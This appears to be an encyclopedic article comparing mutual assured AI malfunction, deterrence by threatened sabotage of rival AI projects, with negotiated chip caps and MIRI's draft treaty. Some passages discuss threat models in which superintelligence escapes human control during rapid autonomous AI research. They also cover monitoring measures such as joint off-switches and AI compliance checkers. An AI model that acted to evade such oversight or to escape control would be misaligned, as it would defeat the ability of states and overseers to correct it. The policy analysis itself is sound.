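# Mutual assured AI malfunction compared with negotiated caps on AI chips

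## AI chips, deterrence and arms control: the background

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and negotiated caps on AI chips are two proposals for keeping rival states, above all the United States and China, from racing to build AI far more capable than people. Supporters of MAIM expect states to hold back for fear that rivals would sabotage any project that went too far. Supporters of caps want governments to agree on limits to the specialised processors these projects need, and to check that everyone keeps to them. Both camps borrow from the nuclear diplomacy of the Cold War and assume that building the most capable AI requires a very large number of chips.

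### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models. The best-known kind grew out of the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers designed to draw images and AI researchers began using for training around 2010 to 2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end data centre chips. This excludes the graphics chips in gaming computers, although those chips keep getting faster. A data centre is a building or campus that holds thousands of networked computers with their power supply and cooling. Developers connect AI chips there into a cluster that works as a single machine.

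Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts often measure a mixed collection in H100-equivalents. This is the number of H100s, a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia, that would supply the same computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000.

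A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Software passes enormous amounts of data, much of it from the internet, through an artificial neural network and adjusts the numbers inside the network (its weights) step by step until its outputs improve. Leaving complications aside, the size of the run is a simple product:

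training FLOP = number of chips × average FLOP per second per chip × seconds of running

A chip averaging 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a round figure of about the right order for an H100, would take almost 32 years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen such chips would take about two years, and a thousand would take less than twelve days. A limit on the number of chips therefore mainly slows training, although a tight enough limit could delay a run of a given size beyond any practical use. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

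Inference is the use of a trained model to compute an output from an input, such as an answer to a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that went into training, but a popular service has to answer millions of people. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference took up most AI computing, and they cite an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud business. Large-scale training and large-scale inference both run on clusters of AI chips in data centres, so an observer who sees a full building drawing a lot of power cannot tell from that alone whether its owner is training a new model or running an old one.

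### Why chips are easier to count than algorithms or data

AI developers need data, algorithms, computing power and people who know how to combine them. Anyone with access to a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it and send the copy abroad, whereas a chip can be in only one place and serve one owner at a time. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through computing power on this difference. Thousands of chips in one building, and the electricity they consume, are hard to hide, and a seller can refuse to deliver the chips. Their speed and memory are documented, so two governments can at least argue about the same number. A handful of firms dominate the hardest steps in making chips, so inspectors can start counting there, before the chips are distributed.

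*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The paper proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power developers use for a model and the model's scores on standard tests.

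Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do, because better algorithms get more from the same chips and some specialised systems with dangerous uses need little computing power. A chip count is something like an upper bound on a state's AI projects, and the bound loosens as algorithms improve.

### Superintelligence and the two kinds of deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state might fear that a rival would build such a system and lose control of it, with consequences that would spread across borders. It might also fear that the rival would keep control and use the system to invent weapons or defences that left every other country at its mercy.

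In *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, Freedman gives the standard account of deterrence, in which A stops a rival, B, from taking a step by convincing B that the likely losses outweigh the gains B expects. Deterrence therefore depends on B's beliefs, and a threat fails if B doesn't notice it or take it seriously, even if A means it.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan gives the example of a car owner who fits an anti-theft device and leaves no valuables inside, so a thief has little reason to try. An army does the same when it stations enough troops along a frontier to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens a penalty for it. The thief may get away with the car but risks prison, and the invader may take the territory but risks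 a nuclear attack on its own cities.

Strategists have generally trusted denial more than punishment. Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter in the same volume as Freedman's, explains that an aggressor can easily see troops already in place, but can convince itself that the defender won't carry out a punishment that might widen the war. Punishment also requires knowing who was responsible, which Freedman notes can be hard to establish after cyber-operations and other hostile acts short of open war. A threat to disable a rival's AI project is closer to denial than to punishment, since the attack would take away what the rival hoped to gain, but a state could add punishment by threatening other targets.

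Mazarr writes that success with either kind of deterrence depends on how badly the other side wants to act, how clearly the deterring state has defined the forbidden act and its own response, and whether the other side believes that the deterring state has the means and the will to carry out its threat. He adds that aggressors have acted out of a desperate sense that they had to about as often as out of opportunism, and that a government is hard to deter when it expects to lose everything by waiting.

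### Mutual assured destruction and the ABM Treaty

Nuclear weapons made deterrence the central idea of Western strategy, especially after the Soviet Union tested an atomic device in 1949. In the mid-1950s analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, showed that two huge arsenals would not necessarily deter each other, contrary to what many people had assumed. A well-designed surprise attack on one side's nuclear weapons might leave it unable to retaliate, which would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

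The remedy was a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate. Submarines armed with ballistic missiles eventually provided this ability, because an attacker could not count on finding them. When both sides have it, a nuclear exchange would ruin both, no matter who started it. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Nuclear deterrence also depends on the victim knowing that it has been attacked and whom to strike in return. A large missile attack usually meets both conditions, because it is visible and there is little doubt about who launched it. Even so, both superpowers worried about faulty warning systems and rogue orders, and Freedman traces arms control partly to that worry. Although they could not trust each other, they had a common interest in avoiding a war by mistake.

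Under MAD, a good missile defence can be dangerous because the side that has it could strike first and survive the weakened reply. The other side would then have to build more missiles to get through. To limit this danger, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) in 1972. Each promised not to build a missile defence of its whole territory, but could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States built one at a missile base near Grand Forks, North Dakota. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States activated its system in October 1975 and shut it down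 within months because it cost too much for the little protection it gave.

The two governments therefore used an agreement to preserve their own vulnerability. They checked compliance by what the treaty calls national technical means, chiefly satellites, and each undertook not to interfere with the other's means of observation or deliberately hide things from them. The treaty banned the development of several types of mobile and space-based defences. Because neither side could see inside the other's laboratories, they took this ban to begin only when a component moved to field testing, according to the Arms Control Association. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, citing the need for defences against terrorists and "rogue states",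 and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

The treaty is debatable evidence that rivals will agree to stay vulnerable. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, shows that US leaders had other motives. President Richard Nixon wanted a missile defence programme, partly to use in negotiations, but it passed the Senate by a single vote in 1969, and he came to need a visible diplomatic success as the Vietnam War continued. An interim agreement signed alongside the treaty froze land-based long-range missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number and kept fitting several warheads to each missile, which the agreement did not restrict. A cap on AI chips would similarly encourage the parties to gain capability in ways the cap did not restrict. They could partly address this by counting H100-equivalents instead of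 individual chips, but neither count would include gains from better algorithms.

### Locating chips, capping them and limiting their use

A government worried about a rival's chips can try to locate them, limit their number, or limit what they compute. Proposals often combine these aims, but each requires different evidence.

Locating chips means establishing which sites hold them and whether they stay there. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) distinguish this from checking who uses the chips and from checking what the users do with them. They write about US export controls, but expect the same methods to help with future international agreements. Knowing where chips are doesn't restrain anyone by itself, but both inspectors and saboteurs could use the information to find them. It is therefore useful for both arms control and deterrence.

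A stock cap is an agreed limit on the total number of chips that a party, or an unmonitored site, may hold, whatever the chips are used for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, one of the most detailed, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. A country could still hold a great many chips under inspection.

A use limit is an agreed rule on what chips may compute. The same draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, but allow existing models to keep running. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that negotiators can write a threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. A threshold in FLOP per second limits the size of a cluster, which makes it similar to a stock cap. If the threshold is in total FLOP, it limits the job itself, and inspectors need to know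 how long the chips have been running and on what to enforce it.

Use limits are the hardest to check because the evidence is inside the machines. Checking them also depends on having located the chips, since inspectors can verify only the chips they monitor. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the effectiveness of use checks depends on the share of the world's relevant chips that the monitoring covers.

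In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on both threats and a treaty. The threat of retaliation kept each from attacking, and the ABM Treaty kept that threat effective by limiting missile defenses. For AI, it is still undecided whether restraint between rival states should rest on a threat to disable dangerous projects, on agreed limits to chips and their use, or on both. Some critics would give up threats of sabotage altogether.

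## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues make the fullest case for relying on threats of sabotage. MAIM is the part of their strategy aimed at the great powers. They add a nonproliferation policy to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, whom they think no one can reliably deter, and a competitiveness policy that includes making more chips outside Taiwan.

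### The argument in four steps

1. A superintelligence built by one state would threaten the survival of the others, whether or not its builders kept control of it.
2. Rivals that see this coming will not wait for the project to succeed. They will threaten to sabotage it, and will carry out the threat if they have to.
3. They will be able to do so, because the largest AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend.
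4. Every government can work this out in advance. A state that expects rivals to disable its project has little to gain from starting one, so it holds back.

The dilemma in step 1 is central to the case, and the *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025) from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, describes it similarly. The dilemma assumes that superintelligence could defeat a rival's secure second strike. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks suggests that AI might do this by making the oceans transparent enough to reveal submarines, tracking mobile missile launchers, or designing a missile defence that works. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), a commentary on the paper, he concedes that undermining mutual assured destruction is "a high bar", but argues that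 no government would want to bet its survival on a rival's failure to do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to arrive quickly, through an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors autonomously rather than assist human researchers. In the interview, Hendrycks roughly estimates that a company with about 200 researchers might add 100,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. That is nominally the labour of ten million people, although the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Hendrycks imagines superintelligence following perhaps a year later. A rival that was only months behind at the start could then be hopelessly outclassed. The risk of losing control would also be at its highest, because people could hardly supervise research at such a speed. Rivals would therefore want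 to intervene before the recursion had gone far.

In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (TIME, 2025), Hendrycks and Schmidt explain step 2 to American readers by imagining that China is about to build superintelligence first. Washington might then reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. They conclude that Americans should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to reason the same way about a US project. Russia might be the most willing to act, because it has little chance of winning the race.

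The evidence for step 3 comes mostly from how AI companies work today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most of the companies as remarkably lax, and think powerful states could hold up the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money that its competitors would put into research. Secrecy would be no easier, since Hendrycks remarks in the interview that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. It is therefore plausible that a capable state could get at a rival's project, but whether it could set the project back for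 long is more disputed.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the ways of stopping a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder, from least to most hostile. They call any attack meant to disable or delay such a project a "maiming attack."

Espionage is the bottom rung of the escalation ladder. It doesn't stop a project by itself, but a state needs it to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, so great powers wouldn't have to change how they behave.

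The next step is covert sabotage, in which a state secretly damages a rival's project so that it fails or produces a disappointing model. The developers may blame ordinary faults. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Secrecy lowers the risk of a crisis because no government has to respond in public. But it also weakens deterrence, because a state that blames bad luck for its failure learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again.

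An overt cyberattack disrupts a project in a way its owners cannot miss. Hendrycks and Schmidt want the United States to expand its capacity for such attacks and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes. The more a state can do by cyberattack, the less it needs to attack datacentres physically.

That rung is kinetic attack, a physical strike on a data centre or the infrastructure that serves it. Hendrycks calls such strikes extremely escalatory and pretty needless. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens assets unrelated to AI or moves up the existing escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict.

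A state would start on a low rung of the ladder and climb only if its rival carried on. Each rung shows the rival how seriously the state takes the project and leaves time to negotiate before the next. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks have failed to settle what is unacceptable, a state can use an early, limited attack to signal that its rival has crossed a line. This assumes the rival reads the attack correctly, which is one reason they want governments to discuss the ladder beforehand.

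### Keeping the standoff stable

Through the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately maintained a standoff they could have left to chance. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to do something similar, because the incentive to sabotage could otherwise lead to panicky or mistaken attacks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* first proposes making the escalation ladder common knowledge. Each government should know what the others are prepared to do, and know that the others know it, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war. It also proposes keeping large numbers of chips away from reckless regimes and extremists, since a clear ladder doesn't restrain someone who ignores it.

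Moving large data centres to remote places would limit the harm from an attack. Hendrycks takes the idea from the nuclear practice of city avoidance, in which planners aimed weapons at military bases instead of cities. If a data centre shares its power supply with a city, for example, an attack on that supply would also hurt the residents. With fewer bystanders at risk, a threat of sabotage is easier to believe, and carrying it out is less likely to start a war. However, a government that moves its data centres would make them more convenient targets.

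*Superintelligence Strategy* also favours understandings between states not to harden data centres against attack. A state that built its data centres under a mountain would look as if it intended to go ahead despite the threat of sabotage. Its rivals might act before the site was finished, and even a rumour of the plan could alarm them.

Hendrycks applies much the same reasoning to computer security. His commentary uses a scale of security levels on which SL5 can withstand a hostile state, while SL3 or SL4 is enough against non-state actors and insiders. He recommends concentrating on SL3 or SL4. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, he says that superpower-proof security would take many years and make the standoff less stable. He adds that it would damage American competitiveness, because companies might have to dismiss their many Chinese researchers or require security clearances for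 everyone. However, a company open to Chinese sabotage is also open to Chinese theft. That may help stability by keeping the two countries level, but it's hard to recommend to a US government that wants to stay ahead.

Transparency would help states decide when sabotage is justified. Most data centres run everyday services, and a government with poor information might attack one of these centres by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spies alone. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory.

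An inspector who sees enough to rule out a forbidden project may also see valuable secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests giving part of the work to AI. A program could examine the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the operator is complying, which Hendrycks describes as a single-bit signal. Hendrycks and his co-authors regarded this as speculative in 2025. Both governments would have to trust the program, which might be as hard as trusting an inspector.

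The paper also mentions joint off-switches, which states would control together. With a working switch, a government would not have to break into a rival's systems or bomb anything. Both sides could also know in advance that a shutdown would succeed, whereas they could not be sure that sabotage would.

A state can spy, prepare cyberattacks and move its data centres on its own, but it needs its rival's consent for inspections and joint off-switches. It also cannot safely leave its own projects unprotected unless the rival does the same. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, writing that the most basic form of MAIM requires no new treaty but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Those forms are close to arms control, except that the threat of sabotage pushes the parties to negotiate and sabotage is the punishment for cheating.

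### Why the authors reject a moratorium and a national project

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their approach, which they call multipolar, with a moratorium, a monopoly, and a hands-off strategy that would leave AI developers largely unrestricted. They dismiss the hands-off strategy, but their reasons for rejecting the other two reveal more about what they think makes restraint possible.

Under a moratorium, states would stop developing AI either immediately or once tests found that a model had certain hazardous abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that armed forces want precisely those abilities, such as skill at hacking, and so would have little reason to stop when a model acquired them. It calls a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. It argues that verification would not be enough either, because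 without the threat of force some state would eventually break its promise and attempt an intelligence recursion. These are good reasons to doubt a voluntary pause, but they are much weaker objections to an agreement with intrusive inspections and a credible response to cheating.

A monopoly strategy aims to put one project so far ahead that nobody can catch it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Hendrycks argues that rivals would sabotage any such project aimed at superintelligence, since they could easily find and target its data centres. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance.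 Protecting the project against a superpower would also slow it down, and he says in the interview that the United States can no longer assume a substantial lead.

This argument depends heavily on step 2. If Chinese leaders doubted that superintelligence was possible, or were unwilling to risk attacking the United States, a national project would face spies and high costs but might well survive. The danger of losing control would remain either way.

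Hendrycks does not expect companies to slow down voluntarily, and he does not want states to stop competing over AI. In the interview, he suggests that states compete in robotics, drones and chipmaking, where one side can pull ahead without making the other fear for its existence.

### How the standoff is supposed to end

MAIM would postpone superintelligence, but the paper expresses hope that humanity will eventually build it. Its Conclusion describes a future in which AI spreads through the economy and makes states richer, giving leaders more to gain from trade and more to lose from conflict. A period of détente could follow. Under those conditions, states could begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated agreement to share the benefits.

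Each of these conditions addresses a fear that would otherwise lead to sabotage. Joint supervision would prevent one state from gaining a monopoly, and a slow pace would make it easier to keep control. An agreement on benefits would give the countries behind in AI a reason to let the work continue. The Conclusion gives no date for any of this and does not define the supervising body. Hendrycks says in the interview that a multilateral arrangement would come "much later on".

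The plan therefore depends on the standoff lasting until relations improve, even though each side would spend that time spying on the other and preparing to disable its most valuable machines. It is some encouragement that the superpowers reached agreements during the Cold War while aiming missiles at each other, but they did not have to agree on how to build a dangerous new technology together.

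### The 2025 restatement: preemption to buy time

Much of the early criticism of MAIM focused on how it differed from mutual assured destruction. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, for example, questioned whether retaliation would be as reliable, and whether a victim could tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a project before any attack because it sees the project itself as an imminent threat. The state needs no proof of who attacked whom, and the prospect of sabotage can deter a project even if its owner would never find out which rival was responsible. They compare MAIM with US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

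The earlier texts were less consistent. In their TIME article, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the United States must make clear that any destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". The summary in Hendrycks's commentary describes states that "may preventively sabotage" each other's projects, and "preventive" is arguably the better word. Strategists usually use "preemption" for a strike against an imminent attack and "prevention" for earlier action against a growing danger. Sabotage a year before a rival expects to reach superintelligence looks more like prevention, which governments find harder to justify.

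Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that MAIM creates the risk of war. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues had warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger, which would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that states already have a reason to sabotage one another, and that the ladders, talks and inspections would turn "unstructured preemption" into something more predictable. Their reply is fair about the incentive, but a government that follows their advice would also announce threats and build up the means to carry them out, which could make a nervous rival more likely to attack first.

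Rehman and colleagues raised a further objection. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one that suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a project costs C, would be worth V if it succeeded, and faces a probability q of sabotage. Leaving other risks aside, the project is worth starting on average whenever

(1 − q) × V > C

If success would be worth a hundred times what the project costs, the project is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 99% likely. Threats higher up the escalation ladder would add to the potential losses, and a government that feared losing control of the AI would value success less.

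Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state facing a robust response would race regardless of the consequences, but argue that MAIM would be useful even if one did. The state would have to divert resources from research to protection. If rivals had reserved their gravest threats for an intelligence recursion, the state might also avoid one and choose safer methods. If it ignored every warning, rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider what to do next. Hendrycks and Khoja need MAIM to work only "for some years", until states can move to deterrence based on better verification.

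In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety propose verification by human inspectors, whom the United States and China would place inside each other's leading AI companies. They credit the idea to Hendrycks. The inspectors could read internal records and question employees, but could not run anything. Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough to police a ban on autonomous AI research. They are not very worried about the loss of trade secrets, because they believe capable states can already steal most of them.

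They keep deterrence as a fallback. If either government refused or expelled inspectors, the other could still use export controls or sabotage to slow that government's AI projects. This fits the 2025 paper's objection that a voluntary moratorium lacked both verification and force. It also brings supporters of MAIM much closer to people who want a negotiated slowdown, although the two groups may still disagree about whether the agreement needs a threat of sabotage.

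### The forecast and the recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make a forecast and a recommendation that are easy to confuse. They forecast that states will sabotage or deter one another's bids for superintelligence, which is why their paper calls MAIM the default. They recommend that governments strengthen this condition and make it safer. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls the forecast descriptive MAIM and the recommendation normative MAIM.

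He tests the forecast on the case of a US project and Chinese sabotage by breaking it into three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- China will then take action that delays US AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

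Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and modest changes to them would move the result considerably. If each claim were 90% likely, the result would be 73%. Still, a forecast can be fairly unlikely even when every step looks more likely than not. The calculation also leaves out the chance that Russia would act where China did not.

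MAIM's proponents vary in how confident they sound. The summary in Hendrycks's commentary says that states "may" sabotage projects, while in the TIME article they expect MAIM to become the default regime as nations recognize the possibility. In the podcast, Hendrycks adds that he is describing where the world might be later, not what Chinese officials think now. This qualification makes the forecast hard to test, because the absence of sabotage so far would show only that governments had yet to take superintelligence seriously.

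One reader who replied to Hendrycks's commentary praised the paper overall but complained that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing that it was a good idea. The reader suspected an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. This suspicion has some merit, since the fourth step works only if governments believe that rivals will act, and a widely read paper can help them believe it. In a list of questions and answers, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on data centres, but they do recommend preparing the means for such attacks and making rivals aware of them. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy site also quotes a supporter who urges policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

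The recommendation is separate from the forecast. A government might think Chinese sabotage likely and try to prevent it by hardening its data centres or promising severe retaliation, or think it unlikely and want to encourage the fear of it to delay AI development. Delaney suggests comparing three outcomes: a standoff that escalates to nuclear war, a standoff that leads to a long joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted US race to superintelligence. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would improve the chances of controlling superintelligence, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks control is almost impossible without a long pause could accept some strikes on data centres to get one, while someone who thinks developers will probably manage without a pause has much less reason to run the risk.

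## The case for negotiated limits on chips

Supporters of negotiated limits also want a long joint slowdown, one of Delaney's three outcomes. They want governments to agree to it openly and check each other's compliance, so that it does not depend only on fear of sabotage. One of the main advocates is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that began shifting from technical research towards policy in mid-2023. Scher and colleagues, who work there, expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, but argue that even a 10% chance would justify stopping.

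Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare an international halt with a world like MAIM. They rate the risk of war as high in the MAIM-like world and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low under a halt. Both work at MIRI and favour a halt. Their comparison also makes a halt look somewhat better than it should, because it assumes the halt is already working and so skips the hardest step, which is persuading governments to set one up.

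### Why the limit would fall on chips

Governments would ideally limit what AI models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the model already exists. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it begins, so a FLOP limit can take effect before anyone has built the dangerous system. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the ability to make this estimate in advance as a main reason for writing the agreement's limits in FLOP.

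Acting early also keeps the rules simpler. If a model could already do AI research by itself, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained next. Scher and colleagues expect controlling use to require much more invasive checks.

The case for limits also rests on how few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to print those processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need. For now, inspectors could monitor most of the world's production by monitoring a few firms. This may become harder, because China has a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI*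 (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, also describes computing power as measurable and concentrated in a small number of companies.

Scher and colleagues want an agreement because they think restraint by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

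### Four forms of limit

A national ceiling would limit how many H100-equivalents a country could hold, much as the 1972 interim agreement limited numbers of missile launchers. It would restrict what a government could do if it later broke the agreement, but it would also restrict ordinary AI services, and the parties would have to settle on a ratio between their totals.

A production ceiling would limit how many new chips factories make each year. Chips usually last only a few years, so this would eventually limit the total as well:

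long-run chip stock ≈ chips made per year × years each chip lasts

If a cap held production at three million H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasted five years, the world's stock would settle at about 15 million. The cap would not at first affect the chips people already own.

A cap on unmonitored clusters would let anyone own any number of chips but keep only a few of them together without inspection. This stock cap applies to individual sites and does not limit the national total.

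A cap on training size restricts how chips are used by limiting the FLOP that go into training one model. A company with a million chips could use them to answer any number of customers' questions, but not to train a model above the threshold.

A proposal's name does not always show which of these it contains. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to draft, mainly bans developing AI systems above a threshold, although its title sounds like a cap on the world's chips.

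### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft has fifteen articles, each with commentary and historical precedents. The researchers describe its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

Under the November draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Both would have to agree before the council took any new step, and either could veto the Coalition Technical Body, the agency in charge of inspections. The agency's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Another version of the training rules, *Article IV*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would let two thirds of a council grant exceptions and would keep information about lawful training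 runs inside the agency. The November draft would give the two leading powers more control and more information, since each would have a veto and receive everything the agency learns.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and bans adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model. To get approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, give the agency supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, so either government could block such a run anywhere in the coalition. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the agency could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

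People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a ban on them would be nearly impossible to enforce.

Article V, on consolidation, would require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government had declared and that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, and their owners would keep them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction.

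The article gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate all such clusters. An appendix sets a longer schedule, with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 on day 10, those above 100 on day 100, and the rest within two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few very large facilities, so inspectors would reach most of the computing power long before they reached most of the sites.

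Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Article VII would require continuous checks on what the declared chips compute. If the checks could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

One way to separate training from ordinary use is to slow the connections between chips. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a chatbot mostly sends out text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

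Articles VIII and IX restrict research on more capable general AI, on cheaper ways to train it, and on better AI chips. The rules as a whole limit quite different things:

| Part of the draft | Main rule | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article IV | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval needed above 10²² | Use |
| Article V | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside declared sites | Stock, but only at unmonitored sites |
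| Article VI | Tracking of new chips, with an optional ceiling on yearly production | New supply, if the council sets a ceiling |
| Article VII | Continuous checks on declared chips | Use |
| Articles VIII and IX | Bans and controls on some AI and chip research | Knowledge |

The draft has no national ceiling. The council may limit yearly production to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it leaves the agreement, but the draft doesn't specify a number. The closest provision to a national limit would require countries that withdraw to hand over or disable all their larger clusters.

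Letting members keep their chips makes the agreement easier to accept, but it also means that a government could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and write that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable, and they trust inspections and the threat of enforcement to deter cheating. Consolidating the chips in a few known places also strengthens that threat by making them easier to disable. The draft's commentary uses the term "deterrence-by-denial" for this, as do supporters of MAIM.

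### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents makes more sense beside the training thresholds. In practice a chip achieves only part of its top speed, a share known as its utilisation. At a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s together perform 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They would need 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. To reach 10²⁴ they would need a hundred times as long, about four years. The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters:

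| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours |

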